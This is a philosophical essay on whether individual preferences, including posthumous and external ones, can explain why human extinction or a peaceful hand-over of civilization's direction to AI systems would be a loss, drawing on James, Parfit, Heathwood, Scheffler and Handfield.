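# Can individual preferences account for concern about humanity's collective fate?

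## The question and the concepts it needs

Many people think human extinction would be a great loss but find it hard to say what the loss would consist of. The deaths are an obvious part of it, since a catastrophe that killed everyone tomorrow would deprive billions of people of decades of life. But as Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions of people will also die if humanity continues, many of them early and painfully. Extinction seems to be different because nobody comes afterwards. A related worry is that humanity might stop directing its own future, whether it survives or dies out gently.

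In the handover case, everyone now alive lives well to the end, and after their deaths AI systems rather than people direct civilization. Nobody dies early or suffers in the transition, but many people would still feel that something had been lost. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, uses a closely related case in which no new people come into existence, the final generation lives out its days, and humanity goes extinct around the year 2200. He chooses this case to exclude the badness of premature death from the comparison, leaving only the absence of a future.

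Who, if anyone, loses in the handover case? People now alive are one candidate, but by stipulation they live well until they die. Much of the dispute is about whether anything after their deaths can affect how well their lives went.

Another possibility is that the loss falls on people born later, though the case leaves open whether there are any. If there are, they may have complaints about living under AI direction, but those complaints would not show that anyone alive today had lost something. If there are none, the world lacks the good lives they would have led. That is a loss on what Fanciullo calls the "welfare aggregation view", which holds that the value of humanity's future depends only on how many lives it contains and how good they are. The loss falls on no one, since a person who never exists cannot be worse off. On this view, who is in charge does not matter in itself, so if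 total welfare were just as high under AI direction, there would be nothing to regret.

The last candidate is humanity itself, as distinct from any of its members.

### Individualism and holism

Individualism is the view that an outcome is better or worse only because of what it means for individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* cites a well-known statement of this view, Joseph Raz's "humanistic principle", which holds that the goodness or badness of anything ultimately derives from what it contributes to human life and its quality. Extended to animals, the principle becomes roughly welfarism, the view that every moral reason rests on somebody's welfare. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, give a preference-based version, on which morality is essentially about welfare and welfare is about preferences. They add that some of their colleagues consider this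 belief unsound and old-fashioned.

Individualists hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. This does not imply selfishness, since an individualist can give up everything she has for strangers. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a universe containing one stunning Vermeer and nothing else. Anyone who thinks that universe is better than an empty one rejects individualism, because there is no one in it for whom the painting could be good.

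Holism is the view that humanity or its civilization has value that is not made up of the welfare of individuals. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, sets out two reasons for preserving humanity. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that sustaining humanity is the fitting response to its "final value", the value it has for its own sake, regardless of its use to anyone. On this second view, humanity resembles a great work of art or a natural wonder, and people who grasp its value will be disposed to sustain it. Holists usually grant that welfare matters too. Frick, for example, wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state and sees much less point in its surviving in a grim one. Fanciullo, who rejects such views, calls them "additional value views" because they add something to the welfare of future people rather than replacing it.

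Holists also don't need to claim that humanity has feelings or a welfare of its own. Mogensen notes that on some views, ecosystems and species matter in their own right even though they have no interests in any meaningful sense. Holists can treat humanity the same way. They can say that perhaps nobody loses in the handover case, but that the outcome is still worse.

It is less clear what the valuable thing is. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers often write as though humanity were some kind of corporate entity, which would remain the same even if different people replaced all its present members. She tests this idea by imagining a virus that removes people's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but without complex language, art or science, and she suspects many would say that humanity had not survived. The handover case raises a similar doubt, since people may still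 exist but no longer do one of the things that seemed to matter.

How much a holist minds the handover depends on what she already values, so holism alone does not establish that it is a loss. According to Mogensen, a holist who wants to conserve an existing thing of value will want successors whose minds and bodies resemble ours, while one who cares about the values that govern the future can accept very alien descendants, as long as they became alien for good reasons.

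Some arguments are hard to classify. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, for example, hold that letting humanity end would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for future generations. Fanciullo classifies this as an additional value view, and it does appeal to something beyond the welfare of future lives. But on their account the wronged parties are individuals, so the argument may have more in common with individualism than with Frick's view.

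### How a life can go worse

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A donation to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, without being good for the donor. Similarly, a long human future might be very good without being good for anyone alive now. An individualist who wants to argue that losing this future would harm someone alive now has to show that the future would be good for that person.

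Theories of welfare fall into three standard families. Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories hold that it consists in the satisfaction of a person's preferences. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people, and that their goodness does not reduce to pleasure or to getting what one wants. The families disagree about whether events that a person never experiences can affect that person's welfare. The usual test is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you, for the rest of your life, the convincing illusion of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. Hedonism implies that life on the machine can be as good as the real thing, while desire theories imply that it is missing something, because the person wanted to write a novel and has not written one. Hawkins (2016), in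 *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, reports that many philosophers take the example to refute every theory on which welfare depends only on mental states, and warns that its implications are more complicated than people usually realize.

On hedonism, the handover cannot affect how well life goes for anyone now alive, because it happens after their last experience. They might dread it beforehand, and the dread would be bad for them, but it would be just as bad if the handover never came. The simplest desire theory gives a different result. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) explains that, on standard versions, a person's preference is satisfied if and only if the state of affairs she wants comes about; she need not feel anything. If it does not come about, her preference is frustrated and things have gone worse for her. Most desire theorists add that the stronger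 the preference was, the worse they have gone. So the handover is bad for a person who strongly wanted people to go on directing civilization, even if she never finds out about it.

Objective list theories also allow losses that nobody notices. If friendship is on the list, a woman whose closest friend secretly despises her is missing a good, however happy she feels. But friendship and knowledge are part of a person's own life, and an event long after her death does not obviously take either away. A list theorist could add an item such as "belonging to a civilization that endures", but would then have to argue that this is good for people, even those who do not care about it. Only the desire theory implies that a person loses if something she wanted does not happen, without a further premise about which things are worth having, so the individualist answer to holism relies on it.

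Not every desire theory can account for concern about humanity's collective fate, however. Heathwood himself has proposed that what a person is never aware of does not affect her welfare, and *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* likewise argues that something benefits a person only when she prefers it and is aware of it at the same time. On either proposal, a handover that happens after everyone now alive has died harms none of them. Desire theories also differ in how they evaluate a whole life. One method adds up all the satisfactions and frustrations of a person's particular preferences. "Global" versions, which Derek Parfit thought superior, count only her preferences about her life as a whole or about some part of it considered as a whole. A preference about what AI systems do in the next century is not, on its face, a preference of this kind, so a global theory may well exclude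 it.

### Preferences about oneself, about others and about what comes after

In this report, a person has a preference when they want one state of the world rather than another. Some preferences are about one's own life, such as a man's wish to finish his degree before he turns forty. An external preference is about what other people have or how they live. *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (Sobel 1998) mentions rich people who vote for progressive taxation because they prefer a more equal distribution of wealth to one that suits their own interests. A posthumous preference is about what happens after its holder's death, such as a widow's wish that her children bury her beside her husband.

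These labels can overlap. A grandfather's hope that his grandchildren will still be on speaking terms thirty years after his death is both external and posthumous. The widow's wish is posthumous but mainly about herself, or at least about her remains. Some preferences, like the wish to preserve a rain forest, are about neither oneself nor other people. People now alive may wish that humans rather than AI systems should direct civilization after their deaths. That wish is posthumous, and for most people who have it, it is also external, since it concerns how later generations live. Philosophers doubt whether either kind of preference bears on a person's welfare.

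The scope problem is that many of the things a person wants seem to lie outside her welfare altogether. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett suggests that preferences differ in their objects and also in their "targets", meaning the person for whose sake one has them. A parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. People who want humanity to flourish presumably vary in the same way, and many would say they want it for the sake of future people or humanity rather than their own. If only preferences held for one's own sake bear on one's welfare, the individualist answer covers less of this concern than it first appears to.

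### Lowering welfare and deserving moral weight

Saying that people's preferences about humanity's future "count" can mean two things. It can mean that a person's life goes worse if her preference is frustrated. It can also mean that other people ought to give her preference some weight when they decide what to do, which can be true even if ignoring it doesn't make her life go worse.

Sobel gives the clearest treatment of the difference. He asks whether you would rather see 10,000 acres of rain forest preserved or your career get an important boost. A person could sincerely choose the forest, but we wouldn't ordinarily conclude that preserving it would do more for her welfare than the career boost. Sobel uses the example to pose a dilemma for anyone who defines welfare in terms of preferences and holds that morality should promote only welfare. An "inclusive" theory counts everything a person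 prefers, all things considered, as making her life go better. Nobody could then knowingly sacrifice her own welfare for a cause, because whatever she most prefers is by definition best for her. If an "exclusive" theory leaves some preferences out, welfare no longer covers everything that matters to her, and it becomes puzzling why morality should attend to her welfare alone.

Sobel keeps welfare narrow but lets moral weight range more widely. Under what he calls the autonomy principle, an informed person decides for herself what her share of moral weight should support, and she may choose the rain forest. Overriding that choice, he suggests, is like being a waiter who hears a customer order salad, asks what she would want if health were no concern, and then brings her ice cream because she said she wanted it. By contrast, Sobel lists Thomas Nagel, T. M. Scanlon, Ronald Dworkin and John Harsanyi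 among those who think welfare is too broad a basis for moral concern, so that something might improve a person's life and still place no demand on anybody else.

The distinction matters for the handover case because individualists claim that a handover damages the real individual interests of people now alive. Strictly, that claim requires that people's lives go worse when their preferences about the future are frustrated. If those preferences merely deserve weight, there may be a good reason to respect them, perhaps a strong one, but nobody is worse off when others disregard them. This weaker claim may be easier to defend, but holists could still reply that the individualist has found a reason to act without identifying anyone who is made worse off.

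There are four competing positions on the handover case. The inclusive preference view counts all of a person's preferences towards her welfare, so people who want humans to stay in charge lose by the handover. The own-life restriction counts only preferences about one's own life, which leaves most concern about humanity's fate outside welfare. Some philosophers would exclude external preferences, which are preferences about other people's lives, from moral decisions even if satisfying them benefits the people who hold them. Holists think that humanity's value does not come from anyone's preferences, and that people want humanity to flourish because they recognize that value. The disagreements are about whether a person can lose from something she never experiences, whether she can still lose in this way after she dies, whether her external preferences give anyone else a reason to act, and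 whether wanting humanity to continue creates its value or responds to it.

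## The case for counting every preference

William James's 1891 Yale address, *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, offers a simple reason for giving weight to every preference, whatever it is about. James first imagines a universe that contains only physical and chemical facts, with no God or spectator. He thinks no state of this universe could be better than any other, because physical facts either exist or don't, and they cannot demand anything. If we add one being who feels and wants things, some things become good for that being. If we add a second, the two may want different things, and we can ask what either ought to do.

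James argues that an obligation exists only where somebody actually makes a claim, and that every claim creates some obligation. He asks why we shouldn't satisfy, for its own sake, "any demand, however slight, which any creature, however weak, may make." The only reason not to that he can imagine is that another creature makes a conflicting demand. So we ought to meet any demand that nobody opposes, and an opposed demand still has weight in proportion to its strength.

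James puts no limit on what a demand can be about, so it can be about the world after one's death. A living person who wants people to go on directing civilization makes a demand in his sense. James also says that good and obligation exist only where there are living minds. If the people who could bring about or prevent a handover are deciding now, those who object meet this condition because they are still alive, even if their wishes concern a time after their deaths.

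He also considers whether the good might consist in promoting the survival of the human species. He rejects this test because its consequences are too indeterminate, remarking that a Sioux philosopher would apply it quite differently from his own audience. He prefers the principle that the essence of good is "simply to satisfy demand", which makes humanity's survival good to the extent that someone wants it.

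The argument has two weak points. Anyone who thinks that a universe containing only a Vermeer is better than an empty one will reject its first step. And even if nothing is good in a world without minds, it doesn't follow that whatever a mind wants is good to some degree. James responds to the second problem by putting the burden of proof on the doubter, who may refuse it. Fehige and Wessels print his challenge at the front of their collection, next to a passage in which John Rawls denies that preferences are by themselves reasons in matters of justice. Rawls holds that the strength of a preference no more shows that we should satisfy it than the strength of a conviction shows that it is true. *Ethical Naturalism and Religious Ethics*, a study of James's essay, calls his moral theory clearly defined but insufficiently developed, which seems fair here.

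James's presumption is still attractive in ordinary cases. If a widow wants her late husband's roses left where they are, and leaving them inconveniences nobody, most people would leave them without asking her to justify the wish. This shows that her wish deserves weight, but not that her life goes worse if someone digs up the roses while she is away and she never finds out.

### From the betrayed friend to the future of humanity

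The usual argument that such things can make a life go worse relies on cases of deception. Thomas Nagel gave a well-known version in his essay "Death" (1970). Suppose a man's friends mock him whenever he leaves the room, and he dies at eighty without finding out. In another version of his life, the friends are sincere, but everything he sees, hears and feels is the same. Most people would say the second life is better for him. His experiences can't explain the difference, since they are identical.

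Nagel also asks why discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy. The natural answer is that they think something bad has already happened to them. If only the discovery were bad, all the harm would have come from the person who told the man the truth, not from the friends who betrayed him.

A hedonist can reply that we are angry with the friends and mistake their wrongdoing for a harm to him. We can test this with a case that has no wrongdoer. A father's strongest wish is for his daughter, who lives abroad, to be happy. Her last letter to reach him is cheerful. She then falls gravely ill, but the letter telling him so is lost, and he dies content that month. To many people, things still seem to have gone badly for him as well as for her, because his strongest wish was not fulfilled.

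Suppose a scientist spends forty years breeding a wheat that resists blight. While she is dying in hospital, a fire destroys the only seed, and her family keep the news from her. She wanted the wheat to feed people she would never meet, and now it won't. Now suppose the fire happens a week after her funeral instead. Her experiences are the same in both cases, and her work still comes to nothing. Anyone who thinks that only the first fire made her life go worse has to explain why the timing matters. Some philosophers think it matters a great deal, because after her death there is nobody left to be harmed.

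The final example is a retired nurse who wants humanity to continue, and to go on running its own affairs, long after she is gone. She has no project that depends on it, and she will never know the people involved, but she cares about it more than about most things in her own life. Fifty years after her death, the handover takes place. According to the inclusive preference view, she, like the father, has lost something because she strongly wanted the world to be a certain way and it turned out otherwise.

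On its own, the deception argument shows only that a loss does not have to be experienced. It doesn't show that the betrayed man is worse off because his preference was frustrated. An objective list theorist can say that he is worse off because he lacks real friendship, and that explanation doesn't obviously extend to the nurse.

One way to choose between the explanations is to change what the man wanted. Suppose he only ever wanted lively company, and wouldn't have minded hearing what his friends said about him. His loss now seems much smaller, which suggests that his preference explains at least part of the original loss. The list theorist can answer that such a man never had much of a friendship to lose, so the test isn't decisive. But it gives some reason for doubt to people who accept that the betrayed man lost something and deny that the nurse did. Between those two cases, the examples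 remove the personal relationship, the timing within a lifetime and the years of work. A critic has to say which of these was essential, and why a preference isn't enough without it.

### Adding up the loss

Since people want incompatible things, the inclusive preference view also needs a way of weighing preferences against each other. James proposes that the best act is the one that produces the "least sum of dissatisfactions". We can write this as a formula:

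L(O) = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ × fᵢⱼ(O)

- O is an outcome, meaning a complete way that things might go, including what happens after people die.
- L(O) is the loss in that outcome.
- i runs over the people whose preferences we are counting, and j runs over the preferences of each person.
- sᵢⱼ is the strength of person i's preference j.
- fᵢⱼ(O) is 1 if the outcome frustrates that preference and 0 if it satisfies it. Whether the person ever finds out makes no difference.

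The loss is the total strength of everyone's frustrated preferences. One outcome is worse than another if its loss is larger.

In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, Ng (1990) writes welfarism as W = W(u₁, u₂, ..., uₙ), where W is the value of an outcome and each u is one individual's utility. W can be any function of the utilities, and only classical utilitarianism requires it to be their sum. An individualist could instead give extra weight to the people who are worst off.

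Adding preferences also requires us to compare their strength between people. Ordinalists hold that preferences only rank options, so they provide no common unit for this comparison. Some ordinalists have tried to derive the comparison from "extended preferences", roughly preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. John Broome argues in Fehige and Wessels's collection that this attempt fails. If he is right, the formula needs a richer notion of strength than a ranking can provide. James does not settle the matter, since he sometimes wants to satisfy as many demands as possible and sometimes weighs each demand by its amount. He also doubted that any single principle could yield a scientifically accurate scale.

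We also have to decide which preferences to include in the sum. Someone may want people to stay in charge only because she expects them to treat animals better than AI systems would. If she is wrong about that, the handover gives her what she really cared about. It makes sense, then, to count only what people want for its own sake. Christoph Lumer, also in Fehige and Wessels's collection, similarly proposes basing theories of rational decision on "intrinsic" preferences.

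We can now apply the formula to the handover case. Compare the handover with an outcome in which people continue to direct civilization. Everyone now alive lives equally well in both, so their preferences about their own lives cancel out. People who don't care who directs civilization after their deaths add nothing to either side. People who want humans to direct it have a frustrated preference if the handover happens, and people who would rather have AI systems in charge have one if it doesn't. Therefore:

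L(handover) − L(no handover) = total strength of preferences for human direction − total strength of preferences for AI direction

If the result is positive, the handover is a loss. The result depends on how many people care and how strongly, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the handover is bad.

If we sum over everyone who might ever live, the formula could easily give the strange result that extinction is better. People who never exist have no frustrated preferences, so extinction would prevent every frustration later generations would otherwise suffer, and the formula gives no credit for the preferences they would have satisfied. We could fix this by giving credit for satisfactions, but we would then have a reason to create people simply because they would be satisfied, which many individualists want to avoid. The simplest solution is to count only people who exist in both outcomes,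 who in the handover case are the people now alive. We can then compare the two outcomes from their point of view, but this leaves open what we owe to anyone born later.

### Bennett and the people who might exist

Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, gives a principled reason for treating possible people differently from actual people. He argues that when it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable, it is wrong because an actual person will suffer, not because a merely possible person faces misery. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, quotes the rule Bennett derives, which is that whether an act is obligatory depends only on the utilities of the people who would exist if we did not perform it.

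Suppose a couple could have a happy child. If they don't, she never exists, so her happiness can't make it obligatory to have her. Now suppose the child would be miserable, and we are evaluating the act of refraining from having her. If the couple don't refrain, she exists and suffers, so her misery counts. Bennett thus gets a reason against creating miserable people without a matching reason to create happy ones. Other philosophers hold related views. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defends a type of maximizing consequentialism but is "pretty sure" that morality is neutral about producing an additional child.

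McMahan thinks that Bennett's rule has an unacceptable consequence. A policy that uses up resources also affects when people conceive, so after several generations it will have produced an entirely different population. Those people may have poorer lives than others would have had, but the policy hasn't made them worse off, since without it they would not exist. Bennett's rule therefore gives us no reason to choose the better policy for the sake of future people. If we reject the rule, McMahan says, people's prospective happiness may be a reason to create them. We don't have to settle this dispute to hold the inclusive preference view, because the preferences of people now alive count either way. Many of them want later generations to live well, which gives us some reason to conserve resources, though that reason is only as strong as their preferences.

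Bennett takes what he calls a "pro-humanity stand", although someone who accepts his rule might be expected not to mind human extinction, provided that nobody suffers. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023), which develops part of this idea into a theory of cultural progress, quotes him as saying that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon. Bennett finds the story exciting and thinks that some of humanity's long-term endeavors are unfinished. He ultimately treats his stand as an unprincipled personal preference and, as Knutzen reads him, doesn't expect it to persuade anyone else.

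If James is right, a preference can have weight without giving other people a reason to share it. Bennett's rule even allows us to count such a preference, provided that a person's utility includes the satisfaction of all his preferences. If nobody performs an act that would keep humanity going after Bennett's death, one of his preferences is frustrated. Bennett exists whether or not anyone performs the act, so his rule allows us to count that preference. Bennett doesn't claim this much for his stand, and anyone with a narrower account of utility will reject this step.

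### Existence value as a precedent

When economists add up value across individuals, they already include people's concern for things they will never see. In "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), John Krutilla observed that many people gain satisfaction from knowing that part of North America remains wilderness, even though they would be appalled at having to spend time there. He argued that preserving a unique natural wonder can be part of their real income. A landowner has no practical way of charging them for it, so market prices leave out their concern. Krutilla thought this especially serious when the damage is irreversible, since technology can produce more manufactured goods but can't reproduce a unique landscape.

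This is the origin of the idea of existence value, the amount people would pay for something to exist even though they will never use or see it. Economists have since tried to measure it, mostly through surveys. In a cost-benefit analysis, they add it to what visitors would pay for access and what other people would pay for timber or electricity. They don't have to assume that the wilderness has interests or any value apart from what individuals want.

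The accounting formula treats humanity's future in the same way, but with strength of preference in place of willingness to pay. This is an improvement in one respect, since a rich person with a mild preference may be willing to pay more than a poor person with a strong one. Krutilla's example also concerns the satisfaction people get from knowing about the wilderness, whereas in the handover case nobody now alive will be there to know. A hedonist could accept existence value as satisfaction of this kind and still deny that the handover harms anyone. But people don't seem to be paying for the knowledge, since someone who gives money to save a canyon would not accept a convincing false report of its survival at half the price.

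The precedent is also better evidence that a preference deserves weight than that satisfying it benefits the person who has it. Economists may describe a wilderness as part of someone's real income, but the person in Sobel's example, who chooses the rain forest over a career boost, might pay a good deal to save the forest and correctly regard the payment as a sacrifice.

### What the inclusive view gains

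The inclusive preference view can explain why extinction would matter beyond the deaths it involves. On this view, extinction would also be a loss for actual people who wanted humanity to continue. The explanation therefore doesn't require any value beyond individuals, or the claim that we owe existence to possible people.

Unlike the welfare aggregation view, counting every preference can also explain why the handover would be a loss even if just as many people lived just as well afterwards. People now alive can lose because they care who directs civilization, not only how well things go.

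The drawback is that the loss is only as large as people's concern. If nobody cared what happened after their own deaths, people now alive would lose nothing from the handover, and the inclusive preference view does not imply that they ought to care more. James suspected that most people cared rather little. He wrote that many of us would openly laugh at the idea that the claims of "Remote Posterity" could rouse us to great effort or sacrifice. He thought only belief in a God who makes demands of his own could do that.

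## The case for counting only preferences about one's own life

On the inclusive preference view, the retired nurse loses something by a handover fifty years after her death. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, rejects the view because of consequences like this. He imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal. He feels for the man and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger later recovers. If every preference counts, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible.

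Philosophers call this case the stranger on the train, after an earlier version in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, calls the general difficulty "the problem of remote desires" and reports that it still has no generally accepted solution. He also cites James Griffin, who thought the breadth of the preference account was both its attraction and its great flaw. People want things all over the world, and many of those things don't seem to affect their own lives.

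A defender of the inclusive view can reply that fulfilling a wish formed on one train journey adds very little to a life, so we shouldn't expect to notice the benefit. That may explain some of our reaction. But Parfit claims that the recovery adds nothing, and most people who hear the story seem to agree with him.

Parfit suggests replacing the inclusive view with the success theory, which counts all of a person's preferences about her own life and no others. Under this theory, the man whose friends mock him behind his back is still worse off, because his preference not to be deceived was about his own life.

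Parfit illustrates the theory with a parent living in exile, who can never learn what happens to his children. In one version, the parent just wants their lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them. Parfit says a success theorist should deny that this is bad for the parent. In the other, the parent worked hard to give the children a good start, and their lives go badly partly because of his mistakes. One can't find work because of the education the parent chose, another has a breakdown, and a third becomes a petty thief. This is bad for the parent, because he wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't one. Parfit thinks the same holds if the children's troubles begin only after the parent's death, though other philosophers dispute this.

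The avalanche verdict conflicts with what many people think about the earlier case of the father who dies content because the letter about his daughter's illness never reached him. They think things went badly for him. A success theorist has to say that they are really responding to what happened to the daughter.

### Does counting everything make self-sacrifice impossible?

Mark Carl Overvold arrived at a similar restriction in 1980 by considering the problem that Sobel's rain forest case raises. If what an informed person most wants is always best for her, and acting voluntarily means doing what she most wants, then she can never knowingly sacrifice her own welfare.

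Overvold's own example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons graduate and lead happy lives. The father plainly gave up a decent life for them, but if all his preferences count toward his own good, he did what was best for himself. Richard Brandt, who had once defended the preference approach, accepted the objection.

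Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, replies that Overvold's argument works only against ranking lives by describing them to the father and asking which he now prefers. Heathwood instead adds up the preferences satisfied and frustrated within each life, including those the father doesn't have yet. The short life gives him what he wants for his sons and not much else. In the long life he feels guilty about the college for a while, but he gets over it and gets many other things that he comes to want. The long life is therefore better for him, although he knowingly prefers the short one.

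This requires that a person can know what she will want later without being moved by it now. Heathwood points out that people who avoid the dentist do this all the time. He also imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In one, she would live in decadence and enjoy it while everyone else was miserable. In the other, she would toil and hate it while everyone else flourished. Whichever she chose, she would stop caring about the others. She can see that the decadent life would satisfy more of her preferences, but she can't bring herself to choose it.

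A harder case for Heathwood is Alice, who badly wants to go dancing on Friday night but volunteers at a soup kitchen instead. She gives up nothing in later life, and since she stays at the kitchen all evening, she presumably wants to be there more than at the disco. So it seems she made no sacrifice. Heathwood answers that this depends on what she would have wanted at the disco. She would probably have wanted to hear the next song and thought less and less about the kitchen, in which case the disco would have been better for her. If she would instead have spent the night wishing she were at the kitchen, he no longer finds it intuitive that she gave anything up.

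I think this is a good answer to Overvold, since it shows that someone can count every preference and still allow for self-sacrifice.

Heathwood's way of counting also fits the accounting formula, which counts the preferences that people have within each outcome. But it has the odd result that the steadier a person's concern for a cause, the harder it is for her to sacrifice anything for it. Suppose two women each turn down a comfortable career to work on keeping humans in charge of civilization. Had they taken the comfortable jobs, the first would have lost interest in the cause within a year, while the second would have cared about it for the rest of her life. On Heathwood's view, the first woman makes the larger sacrifice, because the comfortable life would have contained less frustration for her.

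The reply also doesn't solve the problem of the stranger on the train, whose recovery still makes Parfit's life go better if every preference counts. Heathwood's own theory, in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2005), is narrower than the simple theory he defends in the reply. It counts only satisfaction that the person perceives, so it excludes the stranger's recovery, but it also excludes the nurse's loss. The inclusive view therefore survives the objection from self-sacrifice but still needs an answer to Parfit.

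### What makes a preference about one's own life?

One problem with the own-life restriction is that nobody has found a clear way to state it. Parfit admits that it may be unclear what the restriction excludes. A woman could want her life to be one in which all her preferences are satisfied, whatever they concern. If that preference is about her life, the restriction excludes nothing.

Parfit answers by distinguishing real changes from "Cambridge" changes. If he cuts his cheek while shaving, he really changes. It also becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Similarly, if the exile says he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well, he is only stating in a roundabout way what he wants for his children. The analogy helps with such rewordings, but it can't be the whole test. When a dead parent's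 mistakes ruin his children's lives, nothing really changes in him either, yet Parfit thinks this loss counts.

We can test more precise proposals on three people. The first is the exiled parent. The second is a campaigner who spends thirty years working for a treaty that keeps people in charge of civilization, and dies before the treaty collapses. The third is the nurse, who hopes for the same thing as the campaigner but has never worked for it.

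Overvold's proposal is the most precise. He counts a preference only if what the person wants could not be the case at a given time unless she existed then. This includes the parent's wish to read to his children but not his wish for them to flourish, because they could flourish without him. It also includes the campaigner's wish to give a speech, but excludes her wish for the treaty to last and the nurse's hope. The proposal gives the right result about the stranger, but it also implies that the campaigner loses nothing if the treaty collapses while she is still alive, which is hard to accept.

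The proposal may also count too many preferences. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, Brandt (1991) notes that one of a person's major interests may be to act morally. That is a preference about herself, so acting morally might never be contrary to her self-interest. Brandt finds this somewhat counterintuitive, and it brings back part of the problem Overvold set out to solve.

Another proposal, closer to Parfit's, counts a person's preference to succeed at what she tries to do. The parent is then worse off because of his own mistakes but not because of the avalanche. The campaigner is clearly worse off if the treaty collapses because of a loophole she drafted. If it collapses because a volcanic eruption brings down the governments that enforced it, her case looks more like the avalanche, although most people would say her life's work came to nothing in both cases. The nurse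 is no worse off, since she never tried to affect the outcome.

We could instead count any preference that a person has built a good part of her life around, whatever it concerns. The avalanche then makes the parent worse off, and the treaty's failure makes the campaigner worse off, however it fails. This also handles an objection that Heathwood raises against both Parfit and Overvold. Many sports fans want their team to win as strongly as they want things for themselves, and a victory seems good for them even though it isn't about them. The drawback is that a preference's subject no longer decides whether it counts, so a wish about how strangers live in two hundred years can count if somebody has devoted enough of her life to it.

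### Projects that need a future

On either of the last two proposals, much concern for humanity still counts, because many people have projects that later generations must carry on. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, compares our dismay at imminent extinction to that of people who planned to have children and then discover they can't. If humanity ends soon, many of the movements and enterprises people have committed themselves to will stop early.

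In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler develops this thought with two scenarios. In the doomsday scenario, you live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that most people would be appalled and would find much of what they do less worthwhile. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that will take decades to help anyone.

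Some of that reaction is horror at the early deaths of people we love. Scheffler therefore adds the infertility scenario, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early, but no one is born either. He expects the same loss of purpose. He also observes that people live fairly calmly with the knowledge that everyone now alive will die. The prospect that nobody will come after them seems to disturb them more.

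These are conjectures about how people would react if they knew what was coming. A hedonist can agree that such people would be miserable but say that the misery is the only harm. For the success theorist, the cancer researcher is worse off even if she never hears about the asteroid, because her work fails. Scheffler's own conclusion is broader. He thinks the value of many ordinary activities depends on there being future people who value similar things, and he later argued that people also value humanity itself.

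In *A good exit*, Handfield thinks our most powerful reason to prolong the species is the loss that Lenman and Scheffler describe. He assumes that projects need a substantial but finite future to have value, so the loss falls mainly on the last few generations, and people who lived long before the end lose little or nothing. If people abandon philosophy shortly after his death, he says, that threatens his projects much more than Plato's, which have already continued for a long time.

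There may be exceptions among past people who made sacrifices for posterity. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that causing extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Handfield can allow for this, because he says we can treat an act today that redeems a past sacrifice as a benefit to the earlier generation.

A handover to AI would damage personal projects less than extinction would, because AI systems could carry on many of them. If they finish the researcher's work and people are still around to receive the cure, she has succeeded. Handfield thinks cultural continuity matters, not membership of our biological species. If unrelated, distant aliens produced the achievements we hope for, we would not benefit, because they would not be continuing anything of ours. AI systems that had learned from human culture and took up its unfinished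 work would be. A handover therefore need not defeat a project that only requires somebody competent to continue it. The campaigner would still lose, since her project was to keep people in charge, and so might a teacher who spent his career preparing his students' generation to govern itself and pass that skill on.

Handfield suggests that our own lives might lose value if our descendants committed vicious injustices or destroyed our greatest works of art. A successor civilization that kept the campaigner's institutions running to oppress people might be worse for her than no successor at all.

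### Some generation has to be last

Extinction will come eventually, so some generation must see its projects cut short. In a passage that Handfield quotes, Lenman says that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when this happens. He also denies that humanity could die young the way a person can. Today will seem like the childhood of the species if people go on for countless millennia, and like its old age if they disappear tomorrow. Neither lifespan is the proper one unless history has some goal that it would be tragic not to reach.

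Handfield replies that postponing extinction always benefits someone. He sets this out in a simple model:

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here n is the number of generations there will ever be, and wᵢ(n) is the welfare of generation i. The term pᵢ stands for "private" goods, which generation i produces and enjoys itself, and sᵢ(n) stands for "shared" goods, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects.

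Suppose each generation gains 5 units of shared goods from each of the two generations that follow it. The table shows the shared goods of the last few generations if humanity ends after generation 10 and if it ends after generation 11.

| | Generation 8 | Generation 9 | Generation 10 | Generation 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends after generation 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | never exists |
| Humanity ends after generation 11 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

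The table shows Lenman's point. In both rows, the last generation gets nothing and the one before it gets half, so delaying extinction only moves the loss to later generations. But generations 9 and 10 each gain 5 units from the delay. Generation 11 gets no shared goods, but the delay doesn't make it worse off, because without the delay it would not have existed. Whatever the date of extinction, delaying it benefits someone and makes nobody worse off.

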